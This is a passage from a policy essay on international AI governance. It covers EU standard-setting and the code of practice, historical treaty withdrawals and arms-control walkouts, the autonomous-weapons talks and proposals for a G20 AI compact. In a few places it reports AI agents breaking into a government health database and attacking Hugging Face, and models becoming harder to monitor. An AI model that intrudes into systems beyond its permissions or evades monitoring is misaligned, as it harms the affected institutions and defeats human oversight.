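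Outsiders can see little of this work. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings (CADE Project, *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*). The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the standards bodies' code of conduct requires transparency and that every meeting begins with a reminder of it. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but can only recommend changes, opened an inquiry in September 2025. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

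The European standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the reference to EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI systems, did not appear in the EU's Official Journal until October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including quality management, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

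The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, and many of those duties will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Anyone who blocks a weak draft in JTC 21 therefore risks leaving the public without protection for longer, a risk the cipher experts did not face. The Commission's latest proposals would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Faster drafting would probably make it even harder for volunteers to keep up.

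Civil society has a little more influence over how officials apply the law. On 16 November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, as one of its two chairs (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The forum only advises, but a group that leaves JTC 21 could still raise its objections there.

### Refusing the European code of practice

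JTC 21 works mainly on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. No standards were ready for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT when the Act's duties for their developers began in August 2025. Independent experts had therefore written a code of practice, with comments from companies, academics and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

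OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said that other parts would harm innovation. For anyone worried about catastrophe, xAI's partial signature is a smaller loss than Meta's refusal. One commitment in the chapter xAI signed requires developers to give named people responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking their most serious risks, with enough staff, money and computing power to do so. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out in detail how developers should do this.

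A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to prove its compliance in some other way, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission warned in 2025 that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information.

So far the refusals seem to have had few consequences for the two companies. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, for information about their models' break-ins and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In an open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarises, three policy groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Their request suggests that the Commission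 had not yet used any of these powers. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

A company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, the maximum would be nearly $5 billion. Meta can be fined only if the Commission finds that it broke the Act, and signing the code would not have protected it completely. But if companies that didn't sign never face closer scrutiny than those that did, the signatories will have less reason to sign the next version.

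## Staying in or leaving arms control and AI treaty talks

A state that refuses a treaty is usually not bound by a higher law, unlike a company that refuses the European code of practice. A government that thinks other countries are being reckless can therefore leave the talks quite easily, but it then loses its say in the outcome.

### How often states leave

Most treaties let members withdraw after giving notice, often six or twelve months ahead. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) complained that scholars had largely ignored withdrawal clauses. He counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, about 26 a year. By a narrower count, states ratified such treaties 74,255 times between 1945 and 2010 and withdrew 572 times, less than once per hundred ratifications. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from routine cases, such as a state leaving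 an old labour convention because it has ratified the new version. In *La dénonciation des traités*, Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022) warns that totals like Helfer's make today's politically motivated withdrawals look routine.

Helfer thought that exit clauses could help the treaty system. A state that knows it can leave will agree to more at the start, as long as leaving is not so easy that members do it whenever a rule becomes inconvenient. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) compares this with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's argument that an economy can benefit when people are free to get out of contracts. Helfer also saw that leaving can give a state more voice, because it gains leverage to change the treaty or can set up a rival one with like-minded states.

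International organisations show a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) collected 488 exits since 1914, of which 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, according to their article for Good Authority. The withdrawals involved 127 states and 90 organisations and occurred in only 2% of country-years, so a typical state leaves an organisation about once in fifty years. They found no rise over the last 10 to 15 years. Then, on 6 January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving 66 organisations (Kauffmann, 2026, *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*). That equals 17% of all the withdrawals von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted up to 2022, though many of the 66 are UN offices that their data might not count separately.

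Research on international organisations has found that states often leave because attempts at reform from inside have failed, and that many later return. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, the remaining members may be more willing to reform after a powerful member leaves, but many regional powers return with little changed, having learned that an imperfect organisation can be better than none. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that states that leave also lose reputation and cooperation, because others see them as backing out of a commitment. These findings come partly from fisheries bodies and development banks, so they are a weak guide to arms control, where a state may leave because it wants to build a weapon.

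### Leaving to escape limits

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, and at the disarmament conference in Geneva Germany demanded equal treatment with the other powers. It walked out in 1932 and returned that December after Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted equality in principle. In October 1933 Britain proposed a trial period of several years before Germany would get equal treatment, and Hitler left both the conference and the League of Nations. Germany was already rearming in secret, and by 1935 it was doing so openly. That June Britain signed an agreement allowing it a navy 35% as large as the British one, far more than Versailles had permitted. Germany had therefore gained more by leaving than it had been offered for staying.

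Leaving worked out worse for Japan. A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships and other capital ships for every five that Britain or the United States had. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who accepted the ratio, understood that Japan could not win a building race against the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, demanded parity at the London naval conference, and walked out in January 1936. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70%.

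Britain, France and the United States had meanwhile signed a new naval treaty without Japan. Its "escalator" clause let them exceed the treaty's limits if an outsider did. When Japan would not say what it was building, they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building one of more than 60,000 tons. The clause worked like a conditional pause, letting the three countries keep some limits among themselves without promising to fall behind.

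The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, after giving six months' notice. The treaty had limited American and Soviet missile defences since 1972, so that neither side would need more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller powers such as North Korea. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but three weeks before it took effect he signed a treaty with Bush that cut both countries' deployed warheads. Russia then abandoned START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The larger reaction came in 2018, when Putin presented new nuclear weapons and said Russia had built them because of the American withdrawal. Russia might have wanted them anyway, but a government looking only at the first year would have thought the withdrawal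 had done almost no harm.

A safety-minded government is more likely to see another state leave a treaty for these reasons than to leave one itself. It can prepare by putting an escalator clause in the treaty and by asking for inspections that would reveal a member's secret programme before that member announces its withdrawal.

### Walking out to get better terms

In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe unless talks removed the threat from the Soviet Union's SS-20 missiles. President Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such weapons, but the Soviet Union refused because it already had hundreds in place. On 23 November 1983, the day after the West German parliament approved the deployment, the Soviet negotiators walked out. They seem to have hoped that fear of a breakdown would strengthen the protests in Western Europe, where huge crowds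 had marched against the missiles that autumn.

NATO went on deploying its missiles, American voters re-elected Reagan, and the talks resumed in March 1985. The Soviet Union got weapons in space onto the agenda, including Reagan's planned missile shield. But the treaty of December 1987 was close to the proposal the Soviet Union had rejected in 1981. It eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet Union also dropped its demands to count British and French missiles and to link the deal to limits on the shield.

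The walkout probably did little to produce the treaty and delayed the talks by nearly 16 months. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce military spending and was willing to accept unequal cuts. The breakdown may have alarmed Western leaders, since Reagan took a more conciliatory tone in January 1984, but he also had an election that year and other reasons to worry about war. In Gehlbach's terms, NATO's payoff without an agreement was too high for the exit to hurt it, because NATO could deploy the missiles with or without talks.

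North Korea won concessions by threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1993 it gave three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two modern reactors and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year in return for a freeze on North Korea's existing reactors. The deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The threat worked for a time because other countries feared what North Korea would do outside the treaty. Nobody has that fear of a state that wants stricter AI rules, so such a state's threat to leave is much weaker unless the others need its money, market or approval.

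A walkout can even help the other side. The Soviet Union boycotted the UN Security Council from January 1950 because Nationalist China still held China's seat. When North Korea invaded the South that June, the Council voted to help defend South Korea, and the Soviet Union was not there to veto it. The Soviet ambassador returned that August.

### Going around a consensus rule

States that want more limits have often left a negotiation while staying in the treaty it was held under. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and its members decide by consensus. In 1996 they tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in a year to sign one.

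Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated the treaty in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted several changes, including an exception for Korea. Under consensus rules it could have blocked agreement to press for them, but in Oslo the other states refused, and it did not sign. In December, 122 states signed. Norway used the same method after members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A conference in Dublin adopted that ban in May 2008. Canada, Norway and the others stayed in the CCW throughout, as the browser makers behind WHATWG stayed in the W3C.

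States have used the same approach with other treaties. "Major powers" here means the United States, Russia and China.

| Treaty | Who or what blocked it | Where supporters took it | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on all nuclear tests, 1996** | India, in the Geneva disarmament conference | A vote in the UN General Assembly | All signed, but it has never entered into force |
| **Landmines, 1997** | No consensus in the CCW | Their own conference | None joined |
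| **Cluster munitions, 2008** | No consensus in the CCW | Their own conference | None joined |
| **Arms Trade Treaty, 2013** | Iran, North Korea and Syria, at a UN conference | A vote in the UN General Assembly | China joined in 2020 |
| **Ban on nuclear weapons, 2017** | Years of stalemate in Geneva | A UN conference that could vote | None joined |

The landmine ban achieved a good deal without the major powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing them fell sharply. Recorded casualties dropped from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, partly because wars ended, but they have risen since. Members of the cluster munitions ban had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 179 million small bombs, by the end of 2023. The treaties had less effect on countries that did not join. The United States hardly used landmines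 after the 1991 Gulf War, but its restraint began before the ban existed, and it stopped exporting them in 1992. It sent both landmines and cluster munitions to Ukraine after Russia's invasion, and Russia has used both there on a large scale.

Five countries left the landmine treaty because of Russia. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland followed two weeks later. All five gave formal notice that summer, and the last withdrawal took effect in February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, which the treaty does not allow. Lithuania was also the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties.

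Only five of about 165 members have withdrawn, and most members have no neighbour like Russia. But the five argued that a country cannot safely give up a weapon its likely enemy still has, and that reason would apply much more widely to AI. Russian mines threaten Estonia only if Russia invades, whereas an AI system that escapes control in one country could do damage in any other. A treaty that leaves out the main AI developers would therefore give its members little protection.

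### The talks on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. They did not agree to start drafting rules until 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

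Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that members settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

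The best reason to keep working in the CCW is that the countries with the technology belong to it, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It has also succeeded before. In 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol. But armies saw little need for blinding lasers, whereas drones that find their own targets are useful when the enemy jams the operator's radio link.

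Consensus can also protect countries that want strict rules. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have allowed newer cluster munitions. Some 50 states objected that it would undermine the 2008 ban, and the proposal failed. If supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons left the talks, they could not block a weak text this way, and armies could cite that text as permission.

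Supporters of a rival forum can point to broad support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour midway through the conference, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting binding rules or being open to negotiating them. If nearly all of them belong to the CCW, which has 128 members, they make up well over two-thirds of it, the share needed in Oslo in 1997. Waiting until 2028 also gives armies two more years to buy these weapons and build their plans around them, which will make the weapons harder to give up.

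A strict treaty without the major powers would probably work less well for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Inspectors can recognise landmines and count them in a warehouse, but the same drone can be autonomous or remotely controlled depending on its software. Members could not easily tell whether others were complying, and campaigners could not easily show who had used a banned weapon.

Supporters do not have to choose yet. The seven states could work on the CCW text until 2028 while drafting their own, and announce now that they will call a vote in the General Assembly or hold their own conference if the experts do not recommend a binding protocol by a stated date. A fixed date would keep them from repeatedly accepting extensions, much as a written red line does for a researcher. The announcement would put limited pressure on Washington and Moscow, which have tolerated other treaties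 they did not join. It would put more pressure on uncommitted governments, which would have to decide publicly whether to attend a conference.

### Frontier AI

Talks on advanced AI have not produced a binding text that states could leave. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* observed that the appetite for serious regulation seemed to have waned by the Paris summit of February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

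The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. A country that wants stricter rules might well refuse a vague text, but critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Like a quiet exit, Britain's refusal did not show other governments what it would have signed. A government in that position should publish the sentences it wanted added.

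The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

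The four invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Bengio asked for the strictest measures. He called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft, and for developers to convince independent experts that a system was safe before training it. In the address, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he also rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, saying "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

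Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed narrower agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify compliance. Delangue warned against frightening people with science fiction and wanted more open-source AI, which many safety researchers would consider dangerous for the strongest models. But all four asked for shared rules on reporting incidents.

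The governments were further apart. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration prefers to spread American technology and let its standards become the world's. Russia's representative also wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

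The UN Security Council is a poor place to make binding rules because the United States, Russia and China can each veto a resolution. Four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, tried to work around this by issuing a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center. They did not need other members' approval, but the statement is not binding.

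The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, made their most useful agreement with each other. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that same week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, with the next round of talks due by November (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The channel is still notable because the United States, which opposes global rules, agreed to it with its main rival, without any other country taking part.

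### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four aims:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice problems and intervene.
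- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and that criminals and other bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute had warned Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

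The aims do not limit how powerful models may become or how fast companies may improve them. That makes them easier for Washington to accept, but a company could meet the middle two and keep racing. The first would be much more demanding if the text required companies to stop training systems they could not show they controlled. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so it will be asking other countries to accept rules that it has not yet imposed on companies at home. A British law that took effect only when others passed similar ones would be a stronger opening offer.

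Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead but needs the United States and China to join. The G20 normally works by consensus, but a host can get around an objector. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, most of the other members adopted a declaration without it. Britain could also proceed without the United States, but because most of the leading AI companies are American, an AI compact would lose far more value from its absence than a declaration on debt or climate would.

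### What a middle power can gain without the United States or China

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how AI differs from landmines. Suppose a weapon does 100 points of harm, and the major powers cause 80 of them. Talks that include everyone have an even chance of producing a weak rule that cuts all harm by 10%, for an expected reduction of 5 points. A strict treaty without the major powers cuts the 20 points its members cause by 90%, or 18 points, so it is better even if it has no effect on outsiders.

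Now suppose that the United States and China account for 98 of the 100 points, which may be closer to the position in frontier AI. A strict treaty among everyone else is then worth only 1.8 points, and it beats the weak rule only if it also leads the two powers to cut their own harm by more than about 3%. Other states can avoid the choice by pursuing both, but the strict treaty might offend the two powers and make the weak rule less likely. If the chance of the weak rule falls from 50% to 30%, the expected loss is 2 points, slightly more than the strict treaty gains directly.

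Middle powers should therefore judge any agreement among themselves mainly by how it would change American and Chinese behaviour. A reporting system for AI incidents seems the best candidate. All four speakers at the Security Council asked for one, Burnham's second aim includes it, and the United States and China have already accepted a version between themselves. A group of countries could agree on what counts as an incident and share reports at once, then invite the United States and China to connect their own channel. Governments also have a selfish reason to join, because any of them could be the next target after Australia.

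They can also offer services that the powers might want. Burnham has offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which could save a dozen governments from building their own testing teams. Companies would find it harder to refuse the institute access to their models if twelve countries backed the request, especially if those countries made access a condition of buying the companies' products. The European Union has gone further, since its AI Act applies to any company that sells there, whatever Washington thinks of international rules.

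Middle powers' strongest leverage is over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory those chips need. The Netherlands and Japan have already restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China at American urging. Using the same power to slow American companies would be far riskier, because ASML depends on American parts and these countries depend on American military protection. A threat to do so would hardly be credible, but they could ask for a voice in any agreement that relies on their export controls.

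Chan and Alden warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split the world's standards, and that new UN bodies could prove ineffective. A separate agreement among middle powers could add to the split if its tests differed from everyone else's. Its members would do better to write tests that American and Chinese companies could both pass without sharing secrets with each other.

Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that competition between the United States and China makes coordination on AI close to impossible for now. It advised governments to prepare for a crisis and plan how to reach an agreement afterwards. Chernobyl is a good precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union told other countries only after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. By September governments had adopted a treaty requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, and it came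 into force the following month. They moved that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on such warnings the year before. The treaty did not make any reactor safer, and governments did not agree on binding safety rules until 1994. A country that wants more than a warning system after an AI disaster would also need to draft the stricter text beforehand and persuade some officials in Washington and Beijing to read it.
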